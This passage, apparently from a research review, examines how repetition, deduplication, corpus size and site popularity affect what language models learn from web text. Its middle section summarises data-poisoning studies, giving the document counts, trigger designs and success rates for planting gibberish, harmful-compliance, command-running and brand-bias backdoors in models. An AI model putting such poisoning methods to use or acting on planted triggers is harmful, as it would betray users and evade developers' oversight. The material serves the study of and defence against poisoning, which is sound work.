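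Results on the biographies depended heavily on the prompt. Each biography gave a person's nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random ID code. When prompted with the rest of the biography, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens identified the missing detail almost every time after seeing just 16 copies. It did much worse when prompted with only the person's name.

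The type of detail mattered as well. The models could often produce an email address from any of the prompts. They could produce the ID code when given everything before it in the biography, but not from the name alone. A model can therefore learn one statement from a page but fail to learn or recall another.

Repetition sometimes made answers to related questions worse. Wei and colleagues took items from a benchmark that asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and inserted them into the training data as multiple-choice questions. They then tested the model by having it compare completed sentences. The model had learned the text of the items but not how to solve them, and the more copies it had seen, the less accurate it became.

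### Why wording matters

The difference between prompting with a whole biography and prompting with a name resembles what Allen-Zhu and Li found when their small models memorized biographies in one fixed form. They also varied the wording and the order of the sentences separately, again asking about people whose questions the models had not trained on:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
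|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the words, because shuffling breaks the sequence that the model would otherwise rely on instead of the name. The results for birth dates support this explanation. In the fixed biographies, the birth date came directly after the name, and the model answered 33 percent of questions about it correctly but did poorly on the other details.

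Neither more repetition of the fixed biographies nor a larger model solved the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 682 million weights on 1,350 passes over the biographies, and it still could not answer most questions about people left out of its question-and-answer training. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people in with the biographies, instead of training on them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent, even with one fixed biography per person. This may matter for real models, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team add questions and answers during midtraining.

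When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people several differently worded biographies each, the model also answered questions more accurately about the people who still had just one. Web text describes many people in many ways, so a model trained on it may store a fact from the lighthouse page in a more usable form than Allen-Zhu and Li's first experiment suggests.

Hubble's models trained on ordinary web text as well as invented biographies. When every copy of a biography was identical, they still had trouble recalling its details from the name alone, so training on ordinary text did not fully make up for the lack of varied wording.

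Wei and colleagues then trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens with reworded biographies. If a biography was due to appear 64 times, a language model wrote 64 versions, and a program checked that each contained every detail. The results depended on the prompt:

- When the 8B model had the whole biography except for one detail and chose from a list, it was right 89 percent of the time with rewordings, against 100 percent with identical copies.
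- When it had only the name, it did better with rewordings, at least for biographies that appeared many times.
- The 1B model could not write out the details from the name after training on rewordings, although it could choose some of them from a list.

Identical copies of a text are better for teaching a model to complete it, but if the model is large enough, rewordings are better for teaching it to answer questions about the text.

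Rewording did not help on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. When Wei and colleagues reworded its questions, both models did no better than chance on the originals. This is probably because models of this size and training can barely do MMLU at all. The standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28 percent, where guessing gives 25, so only an exact match with a memorized question could help it.

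### What deduplication changes

Exact copies are common in a corpus that nobody has deduplicated. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, searched the Pile, an older training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for excerpts from 500 documents that its makers had set aside for testing. Each excerpt was at most the first 1,000 tokens of a document. The excerpts should have been new to the model, but 25 percent shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training text, and 2.4 percent appeared there in full.

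Merrill and colleagues also found that models predict the next token of a sequence better when the sequence appears more often in the training data. Much of the text that the largest model copied was boilerplate. One 64-token passage from a software licence appeared about 45,000 times in the corpus.

As with the lighthouse page, deduplication reduces pasted copies of a text to one but keeps separately written articles that make the same statement. In Hubble, the 8B model recognizes a text every time after training on 256 copies of it, but barely recognizes a text after training on only one copy.

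Deduplication favours statements that many people put into their own words over statements that many sites copy. It also mostly removes the kind of repetition that helps recall least. A claim in a press release reprinted on hundreds of sites could give the model only one exposure, while a less widespread claim that people discuss in their own words gives it many.

Real copies often fall between these extremes. Wei and colleagues accidentally included such near-copies in their study. One of the benchmarks they inserted contained groups of items with the same first sentence but different second ones. Their deduplication check did not catch these, so some items in a group appeared many times while others never did. The models then got more than half of the supposedly unseen items right, although the standard models got almost none. Because the models had learned the answers from near-copies,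 Wei and colleagues ruled out that benchmark for measuring the effect of frequency.

The Olmo 3 team made seven copies of its best-rated web pages. In the Hubble experiment, log probability in the 8B model clearly began to rise between 4 and 16 copies. But Olmo 3's copies are identical, so they probably help the model continue a page more than they help it answer questions about the page. Olmo 3's corpus is also more than ten times as large as Hubble's, which may weaken the effect further.

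### The limits of repetition

Too much repetition can damage a model's general ability. According to Wei and colleagues, a 2022 study by Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that performance could fall significantly when repeated text made up more than 3 percent of the corpus. The Hubble insertions were far below that level, and the models trained with them did as well on general benchmarks as those trained without them. Even 256 copies of a single page would not noticeably affect the quality of a large model, so this limit matters for developers deciding how often to reuse their data but not for the repetition of any one statement.

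Developers can also repeat the whole corpus, and each complete pass is called an epoch. The *LMEnt* models trained for one, two, four or six epochs, with the passages in a new order for each epoch. Over six epochs, a fact that appears in five passages gets 30 exposures, and one that appears in 500 passages gets 3,000. Exposure to every fact increases by the same factor, so rare facts stay just as rare relative to common ones.

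This may be one reason why *LMEnt*'s models still answered so few questions about obscure subjects. OLMo-2, which has a similar number of weights but trained on about 4 trillion tokens of more varied text, answered 13.9 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 7.4 percent for the *LMEnt* model. Most of the difference came from rare facts. Unlike another pass over Wikipedia, a broader corpus can add new pages and wordings for an obscure fact. However, OLMo-2's training also used far more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

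### Whether frequent facts resist text in the prompt

A prompt sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training. If a model learns a fact more firmly when it appears more often in the training text, frequently repeated facts should be harder for a prompt to override.

*LMEnt* tested this on facts that its 1B model had answered correctly at some point in training. Each prompt stated a false answer, such as Rome for the capital of France, and then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same fact. At the first checkpoint, the model gave the false answer 58 to 78 percent of the time. After about one epoch, it was much less likely to do so on facts whose subject and true answer had often appeared together. It remained more likely to give the false answer on facts that had appeared in only one to ten updates. The same was true of facts on which its answers had kept changing during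 training, which suggests that it had not learned them firmly.

The model also accepted a false answer more readily if that answer had rarely appeared with the subject in training. For example, if texts about France often mention Rome, a prompt that names Rome would be less persuasive than one that names a city seldom mentioned alongside France.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment by Qinan Yu and colleagues on more models. They gave 31 models false statements about the capitals of 218 countries. Seventeen of the models still gave the correct capital more often for countries whose names are common in everyday text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the two largest of Alibaba's Qwen models in the test, showed no such relation.

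Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for the older Pythia models, so even the least-mentioned countries may have appeared often enough for it to learn all the capitals equally well. Or the frequency of a country's name in general text may be a poor measure of how often it appeared in Qwen3's training data, which is not public.

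Their other results suggest a third explanation, that the models followed the prompt so consistently that frequency had little room to make a difference. With the standard form of the question, Qwen3-14B almost never gave the capital it had learned, and Qwen3-32B did so about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers began the final sentence with "Of course", both models gave the learned capital about 95 percent of the time. Testing a question that produces a rate between these extremes would show whether the effect of frequency has really disappeared.

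Frequency in training is only one influence among several, and often a weaker one than the prompt. When the prompt stated a false capital twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size chose it in 85 to 97 percent of cases. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting a false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat the claim than a single sentence did, typically by about 19 percentage points. A chatbot that searches the web receives passages of this kind, so a page it finds can outweigh a fact repeated many times in its training data.

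## Whether the number of copies or their share of the corpus counts

A model learns a statement better when it appears more often, but training corpora keep growing. Suppose fifty pages name the first keeper of the Skellan Point lighthouse. In a corpus ten times as large, their share is a tenth of what it was. This growth makes no difference if what a model learns depends on the number of copies, but if it depends on their share, the fifty pages have less effect in each larger corpus. Researchers call this loss of effect dilution.

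Two studies from October 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions. One found that 250 documents could plant a behaviour in every model tested, however much other text the model was trained on. The other found that models memorize a text less well when the same number of copies is in a larger corpus.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

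Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 of these documents scattered at random through the corpus. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, the Chinchilla ratio, which a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of text. They ran each combination of model size, document count and amount of text three times, for a total of 72 models.

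The backdoor counted as planted if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is a score that is high when text is hard to predict. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every model by the end of training, but 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor.

A planted document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Model | Corpus | Share of the corpus | Average gap between documents |
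|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 6 billion tokens | 0.007% | 24 million tokens |
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

If the documents had to make up a fixed share of the corpus, and 250 were just enough for the 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the largest model would have needed about 5,400.

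### The same copies in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, the same number of times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The smaller corpus was a random sample of the larger one, so the two contained the same kind of text. On nearly every test, the 8B model's memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger.

The 8B model was trained for 48,000 updates on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger. A text with 256 copies therefore appeared about every 188 updates (0.39 billion tokens) in the smaller corpus and every 932 updates (1.95 billion tokens) in the larger. The gap between planted documents in the largest model of Souly and colleagues falls between these figures. The two studies spaced their copies about equally far apart, so spacing alone can't explain why only one found dilution.

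### Larger models against larger corpora

In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues increased model size along with corpus size, and larger models learn more from each exposure, whereas Wei and colleagues kept the model the same.

Bordt and colleagues separated these effects in small models. They inserted benchmark questions into the training text, then compared the models' accuracy on those questions and on similar ones they had never seen. The difference shows how much the models gained from the copies.

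When models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million weights and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Training the smaller model on more text reduced the gain. Twelve copies raised its accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but at 15 times that amount the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

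Then they increased both together, keeping to the Chinchilla ratio. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Weights | Tokens | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

From the first row to the last, each question's share of the corpus falls by a factor of 13, but the effect of four copies grows. (The last column falls because all four models got about 96 percent of the repeated questions right, while larger models did better on the unseen ones.) So the number of copies can matter more than their share when models and corpora grow together, even for texts whose effect is diluted when only the corpus grows.

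Forgetting may explain why the number of copies alone doesn't determine their effect. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in training and then continued on clean text. After about five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, even 144 copies of a question no longer improved accuracy on it.

The fitted line of Chang and colleagues, on which a gain fades with the logarithm of time, shows how this could lead to either answer. Let N copies fall evenly over a training run of T tokens, let a be the decay constant, and let F be the amount of later text after which a gain has gone. Adding up what remains of every gain at the end of training gives, in units of one initial jump,

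S ≈ aN [log₁₀(F/T) + 0.43] if T is at most F

S ≈ 0.43 aN × F/T if T is at least F

In a short training run, the number of copies matters most, and the size of the corpus has only a logarithmic effect. In a long training run, the effect of the early copies has faded completely, so the result depends on the copies' share of the corpus, N/T.

If forgetting time (F) grows in proportion to model size, as it did in the OLMo experiment by Bordt and colleagues, and the corpus (T) grows with the model at the Chinchilla ratio, then F/T stays the same and only the number of copies (N) matters. If F instead stays at 105 billion tokens, the earlier estimate for a 7B model, increasing the corpus from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens would cut the remaining gain about fivefold, which agrees with the direction of the Hubble result.

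This calculation assumes that gains add together and that the fitted line holds over long stretches of training. Still, it suggests that dilution matters more for current models than the main result of Souly and colleagues implies. Their models trained on at most twice the Chinchilla amount of text, whereas Meta's open model Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

### Runs that change only the amount of data

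Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the size of the corpus while keeping the model size fixed. They trained a 600-million-weight model on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and a 2-billion-weight model on 20, 40 and 80 billion. In all of these runs, 250 documents worked and 100 did not.

For the smaller model, F is plausibly between 9 and 24 billion tokens, so the formula predicts that a fourfold increase in text weakens the effect of a document by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7. If the effect had weakened by a factor of more than 2.5, then 250 documents in 24 billion tokens would have had less effect than 100 documents in 6 billion, and the backdoor would have failed. Any dilution in these runs was therefore at the low end of the predicted range or below it.

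The two studies' measures of learning may hide some dilution. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of documents, so the number needed could be 110 in one run and 240 in another without the difference showing in the final results. If the number needed grew as the fourth root of corpus size, it would only about double between 12 billion and 260 billion tokens. Perplexity also stops being informative once a model reliably writes gibberish. Wei and colleagues used graded measures that respond to partial learning, though some of these reach a ceiling at 64 copies.

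Measurements taken during training give finer evidence than the final results. Souly and colleagues plotted the strength of the backdoor against the number of planted documents the model had seen so far. With 500 documents, the curves for all model and corpus sizes overlapped, so a large hidden difference between sizes is unlikely. With 250, the curves overlapped less closely.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate roughly followed

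success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. Solving for an 80 percent success rate gives β of about 30 when n is 1,000, and about 34 when n is 100,000. A hundred times as much data raises the requirement by four examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, but the weak dependence on n is clear in the results themselves.

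Adding up fading gains doesn't easily explain this. In the same setting, training on another 100,000 clean examples removed the backdoor almost completely, yet it survived when the planted examples were spread among that many clean ones. Seeing planted examples regularly may slow forgetting in a way that the formula leaves out, but the experiment doesn't show why it would.

The number of examples needed can also vary. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number needed for an 80 percent success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate by a factor of 16.

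### How crowded the batches are

Copies can also be spread across training batches in different ways. Souly and colleagues tested this with the language-switching backdoor by continuing to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from a checkpoint about halfway through its original run. They put planted text into 10, 25 or 50 percent of the sequences in a batch, and did this in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch.

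When the share of planted sequences in each affected batch was fixed, the model needed about the same number of them, however often those batches occurred. When that share was higher, it needed more planted sequences in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a behaviour, so a hundred copies in one batch would teach it less than a hundred spread across different batches.

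Crowding of copies into the same batch should rarely be an issue for a statement on the web. If a few hundred copies are scattered over tens of thousands of updates, almost every copy is the only one in its batch.

The result on frequency is less useful here because the longest interval between affected batches was five updates, which gives a model little time to forget. Copies in the Hubble corpora were hundreds or thousands of updates apart. Models can forget backdoors too, since the one in the Pythia model slowly weakened after the planted text stopped and training continued on clean text.

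### Whether a rare trigger has an advantage

Another possible explanation is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on that text does not directly teach the model to write something else after it. Statements about well-known subjects, however, share their words with many other texts, and training on those texts can push the model towards different continuations.

The Hubble results are evidence against a simple version of this idea. Memorization of the invented people's biographies weakened in the larger corpus, even though no web page gives those people a different birthplace or university. A lack of contradicting text is therefore not enough to prevent dilution.

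A subtler version could still be right, because the biographies share phrases such as "was born in" with many other pages, and a model could forget a person's birthplace as it learns what usually follows those words. A unique trigger might be less likely to be overwritten in this way. Neither study put the trigger into ordinary documents too, which would test this by showing whether the number of planted documents needed then grows with the corpus.

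The simplicity of the behaviour may matter more. To write gibberish after a trigger, a model has to learn only one rule, because any gibberish counts. To reproduce a biography, it must store a particular birthplace, university and email address.

A follow-up on a harder behaviour fits this explanation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into assistants that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted documents were meant to make an assistant run one particular command when it met a trigger. A test prompt counted as a success if the assistant ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 2,500 planted documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, the largest model succeeded on only 1.4 percent of prompts. With about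 500,000, it succeeded on 20 percent.

These figures come from single training runs, and the result was lower with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, so the exact relation is uncertain. Hu and colleagues tested the models after clean post-training, which may have removed some of what the models had learned, whereas Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. The difference in difficulty may therefore be smaller than it appears.

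This follow-up used smaller models than the largest in Souly and colleagues' study and kept the corpus the same size throughout, so it does not repeat their comparison at larger scale. It confirms that larger models learn more from the same documents. With about 500,000 documents and a trigger that occurs naturally in file names, the success rate rose from 13 percent in the model with 600 million weights to 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion.

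### Share and general damage

Share matters more clearly when the question is how much bad text harms a model overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text, written ε, and compared them with otherwise identical clean models. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

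The results roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

This is surprising because, as Halder and colleagues show, a standard smooth theory predicts an exponent of 2. In such a theory, a small share ε of bad data moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near its minimum, the loss on clean text rises with the square of that distance.

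A much simpler model, which can be solved exactly, gives a fractional exponent. It is a linear regression in which a few rare examples carry much of the signal. The learner limits how much any single example can count. A higher limit keeps more of the rare signal but lets bad examples do more harm, so the best limit depends on ε.

The exponent depends on q, which is higher when extreme examples are rarer. If the number of weights stays in proportion to the number of training examples as both grow, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If the examples first become plentiful relative to the weights, and ε becomes small only afterwards, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so ten times the share of bad data would do about 4 times as much damage in the first case and 21 times as much in the second.

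Simulations of the regression match both exponents. The link to language models is more speculative. It depends on the assumptions that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit on single examples, and that the loss is very flat in some directions, following a particular statistical pattern. Halder and colleagues offer some numerical evidence for the pattern but call it a modelling hypothesis.

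The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor could stay the same as the corpus grows without contradicting the theory, which concerns performance on ordinary text. A model can learn a planted behaviour while its general performance hardly changes. In the Pythia experiment, the model with the backdoor did as well on standard benchmarks as the original. As a corpus grows, 250 documents make up a smaller share of it and should harm general performance less, even if the backdoor remains equally strong.

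### From a backdoor to a plain claim

The figure of 250 is a poor estimate of how many web pages must state a fact for a model to learn it, because factual statements differ from the gibberish documents in several ways.

One difference is the amount of text that shows the model what to learn. Each planted document contained several hundred tokens of gibberish, and every one of those tokens was an example of the behaviour. The lighthouse sentence is about fifteen tokens long, so 250 pages would contain about 3,750 tokens of it, while the 250 planted documents contained 420,000 tokens in total.

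The tests also differ in difficulty. A prompt with the trigger repeats the exact phrase that the model saw in training. Recall is harder, and in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment even thousands of rewordings of each text produced only partial recall.

Filtering can also affect planted gibberish and planted claims differently. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined what survives when developers use a language model to rewrite web pages for training. The rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims. So although a plain claim may need more copies than gibberish to have an effect, more of its copies may reach the model.

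A model can learn a behaviour from text that only describes it. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the planted behaviour in sample conversations with documents that stated the rule in ordinary text, such as a manual or a forum answer. With the file-name trigger, the largest model succeeded on 93 percent of prompts after training on the statements and on 3 percent after training on the demonstrations. Learning from the statements took hundreds of thousands of varied documents.

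Graf and colleagues tested more directly how models learn claims. They planted text that favoured one real company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then checked whether each model gave new sentences favouring the first company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped. The planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the corpus, and each corpus had twice the compute-optimal amount of text for the model's size under the Chinchilla scaling rule.

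When planted text made up a fixed share of the corpus, its effect stayed roughly the same as the models grew, most clearly at the higher shares. But the larger models were trained on larger corpora, so the same share meant more planted text. At 0.001 percent, the smallest model was trained on about 26,000 tokens of it and the largest on about 520,000. If only the number of copies mattered, twenty times as much planted text should have had a stronger effect, unless the effect had already reached its maximum.

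One reason may be that the web already contains a lot of text about these companies, and a larger corpus includes more of it. The amount of planted text would then have to grow as well to have the same influence. This is a conjecture, because Graf and colleagues did not vary the number of copies separately from the amount of other text about the companies.

Training the models to follow instructions also weakened the preference, although the instruction data wasn't designed to address it. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the model with 709 million weights kept less than 15 percent. A larger model may learn more from each copy in pretraining but show less of that learning after instruction training.

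The lighthouse has no such competition, so it is more like the invented people in Hubble than like Boeing. The evidence suggests that training the same model on more text dilutes a statement of this kind, but that there is little or no dilution when the model grows in proportion to the text.

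## Whether the popularity of a page matters

The studies discussed so far treated every copy of a statement alike, whichever site it came from. But one page about the Skellan Point lighthouse might be on a hobbyist's site that nobody links to, and another on a national newspaper's site. A model might learn more from the newspaper's page because the newspaper is popular.

A page can be popular, and so can its subject. A page or site is popular if many other pages link to it, many people visit it or it ranks high in search results. A subject is popular if many people write about it, so even a page that nobody reads can have a popular subject. Language models learn more about popular subjects mostly because more pages repeat the facts about them.

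A page's popularity could affect whether a crawler collects it, how many copies of its text enter the corpus, and how strongly a model learns from each copy.

### How links give a site its score

Few sites publish their visitor numbers, so researchers usually measure popularity by links. Common Crawl publishes a web graph, a map of which sites link to which, with two scores for each site's centrality, or how well linked it is. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formulas.

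Harmonic centrality is high when other sites are only a few links away:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The sum runs over every other site u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. (This counts links towards v, as Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna do in the paper that Common Crawl cites for the measure.)

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank search results, depends on the scores of the sites that link to v:

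PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u)

The sum runs over sites that link to v, and L(u) is the number of sites that u links to. Each site divides its score equally among the sites it links to. The original version also gives every site a small fixed share, which Common Crawl's formula leaves out.

Suppose the whole web consisted of four sites, with the PageRank scores adding up to 100 percent:

| Site | Links to | Harmonic centrality | PageRank |
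|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Newspaper, history society | 3 | 44% |
| Newspaper | Encyclopedia | 2 | 22% |
| History society | Encyclopedia, lighthouse site | 2 | 22% |
| Lighthouse site | Encyclopedia | 1.83 | 11% |

The lighthouse site is one link from the history society, two from the encyclopedia and three from the newspaper, so its harmonic centrality is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. Its PageRank is half the history society's, because the society links to two sites. If the encyclopedia also linked to the lighthouse site, the site's harmonic centrality would rise to 2.5 and its PageRank to 23 percent, putting it above the newspaper and the history society on both scores.

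One link from a central site can matter even more on the real web. Suppose 100 million sites can each reach a large encyclopedia in three links, which gives it a harmonic centrality of about 33 million. Any site that the encyclopedia links to is then at most four links from all of them, so its score is at least 25 million. A thousand new sites that nobody links to, all pointing at the lighthouse site, would add only a thousand to its score. Harmonic centrality is therefore hard to manipulate with artificial links. Common Crawl warns that PageRank is more vulnerable to groups of spam sites that link to each other.

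Both scores apply to whole sites. A page on Facebook that three people have read gets Facebook's very high score, and a widely read article on a small site does not get a high score of its own.

### What the scores do to a crawl

Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality to set its crawling priorities since 2017, according to Search Engine Land's *Crawl data analysis of 2 billion links from 90 million domains*. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl described the procedure in a forum thread started by Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*.

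The crawler keeps a list of addresses found in earlier crawls, a small preliminary crawl, and the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. It drops any address it has not come across for 13 months. The maximum number of addresses a site can have on the list depends on the site's harmonic centrality rank.

To choose which pages to fetch, the crawler starts with each page's score. It adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for every day since it last found a link to the page, and more if the page was missing or unchanged at the last fetch. It then discards addresses with low totals and takes the highest-scoring of the rest, up to a limit for each site. A few pages score so highly that they are in almost every crawl.

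Centrality also affects where a crawl begins. Allison (2024) asked in *URL seeds?* how Common Crawl chooses its starting addresses, and Nagel replied that it samples every domain, with the sample size set by the domain's harmonic centrality rank.

The newspaper's page about the lighthouse is therefore more likely to be collected than the hobbyist's. Any one crawl misses many sites. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the crawl contained pages from 37.1 million domains, while the accompanying graph of links contained 134.2 million.

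The advantage is limited, however, because the crawler follows sites' restrictions on automated visits and avoids overloading servers. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to have fewer pages in its archive than their rank would suggest. The crawler may collect every page of a ten-page site but miss millions of pages on a very large one.

Some consultants who help websites rank in search engines think that centrality also influences chatbots. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, describes their argument that Common Crawl visits central sites more often, so these sites appear in more of its monthly archives and models train on more of their text. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, observes that the top-ranked sites are also among those that chatbots cite most. He leaves the cause open but thinks it is probably mainly the sites' genuine authority.

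Whether repeated captures of a page become repeated copies in the training data depends on how developers remove duplicates. The Olmo 3 team removed copies across all its crawls, so a page that had not changed in fifty crawls became one document. For FineWeb, a widely used corpus released in 2024, Hugging Face removed near-copies only within each crawl, so the same page could remain up to fifty times.

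Even when developers remove all duplicate copies, frequent crawling makes them less likely to miss a page. If a page has a 5 percent chance of being in any one crawl, independently of the others, it has a 64 percent chance of being in at least one of twenty. A page that the crawler fetches every month is certain to be included. Frequent crawling therefore helps the newspaper's page get into the training data once, but doesn't make the model see it again.

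### Whether well-linked sites make better training text

Developers could give popular pages a further advantage by favoring them when selecting training text. They would have a reason to do this if text from central sites produced better models, but so far it has not.

Li and colleagues divided a cleaned web corpus into five equal bands by the PageRank of each page's site. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text from each band, and another on a random sample from all five. On their 22-task benchmark, the model trained on the random sample scored 27.8, and the other five scored between 26.1 and 27.3. The model trained on the highest-ranked band scored lowest, but the order of the bands may mean little because Li and colleagues could not fully measure how much scores vary between training runs. Selecting pages with their text classifier raised the score to 30.2.

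Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, instead tested ways to choose pages during crawling. They simulated crawlers on a snapshot of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and followed links until it had 20 million pages. One prioritized pages with the most incoming links, a number closely related to PageRank. Another chose pages at random, and a third prioritized pages that Li and colleagues' classifier rated highly.

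Yu and colleagues then trained a model with 411 million weights on each collection. They compared its benchmark score with that of a model trained on pages from the best-rated tenth of the whole snapshot:

| How the crawler chose pages | Score, as a share of the ideal selection's |
|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 69.5% |
| At random | 78.1% |
| Best text | 95.3% |

Developers normally filter a crawl before training on it, which could make up for a poor choice of pages. Yu and colleagues had the first two crawlers collect twice as many pages, then kept the better-rated half. The gap narrowed but remained, with crawling by links reaching 83.3 percent and random crawling 87.7 percent.

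Text from sites that few others link to may even be useful. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) compared several ways of selecting text from an already complete corpus. They used a close substitute for PageRank and two other measures of centrality. Katz centrality adds up all the routes of links that lead to a site, giving longer routes less weight. Betweenness centrality measures how often a site lies on the shortest route between two others. Facebook, Google and YouTube score highest on betweenness, while a small dance-film company and a personal writing blog are near the bottom.

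They trained models with 1.4 billion weights on about 28 billion tokens. These are their average scores on 23 tasks, and on the tasks that test scientific and factual knowledge:

| Text selected | All tasks | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| Highest PageRank | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Highest Katz centrality | 39.2% | 34.4% |
| Lowest Katz centrality | 40.5% | 35.3% |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 41.4% | 35.4% |
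| Best text, according to Li and colleagues' classifier | 42.3% | 38.9% |
| Betweenness mixture, also chosen for text quality | 43.8% | 39.7% |

Badoni and colleagues suggest that central sites teach patterns useful in many contexts, while obscure sites contain specialized knowledge. The mixture's gain is small, though, and was only 0.1 points in models with about 400 million weights. The quality of the text mattered more than where it came from.

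The lack of benefit from PageRank may be partly due to differences between languages. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored 3 million pages from about 530,000 sites with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. Li and colleagues' classifier gave much higher scores to sites in other languages than to English ones. Centrality also varies with language, so comparing all sites together can hide a relation that exists within one language. For this classifier, the correlation between harmonic centrality and text quality was −0.08 across all sites and 0.06 among English sites. Both correlations are close to zero, so centrality is probably not much use for finding good text.

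Ostendorff also simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. The crawler found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages by visiting sites in order of harmonic centrality as by visiting them at random, depending on the classifier. With an ideal order, it would have found four to eight times as many. In a related simulation, the crawler did almost as well as an ideal one by sampling three pages from each site and then fetching more from the sites whose samples scored best. This worked because about half of the variation in page quality was between sites.

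Visiting central sites first also reduced the number of top-level domains, such as .uk or .fr, from 422 to 223, so the crawl would have been less likely to collect statements published in some countries.

Ostendorff found the same pattern in what Common Crawl had fetched. Across 5.7 million sites in an early 2024 crawl, there was almost no relation between how completely the crawler had covered a site and how good its pages were. If each site's unfetched pages resembled its fetched ones, the crawler probably left out about 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it already had. This is not necessarily a fault, because Common Crawl set out to collect a broad sample of the web.

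Li, Yu and Badoni and their colleagues measured how well models do on general benchmarks, and Ostendorff counted pages that classifiers rate highly, without training any models. None of these experiments measured whether a model learns a particular statement. A corpus of unpopular pages can produce a better model overall even if it contains none of the pages that name Edith Varrow. The experiments are relevant to planted statements only indirectly, in that they show developers have little reason to select pages by centrality.

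### How popularity turns into copies

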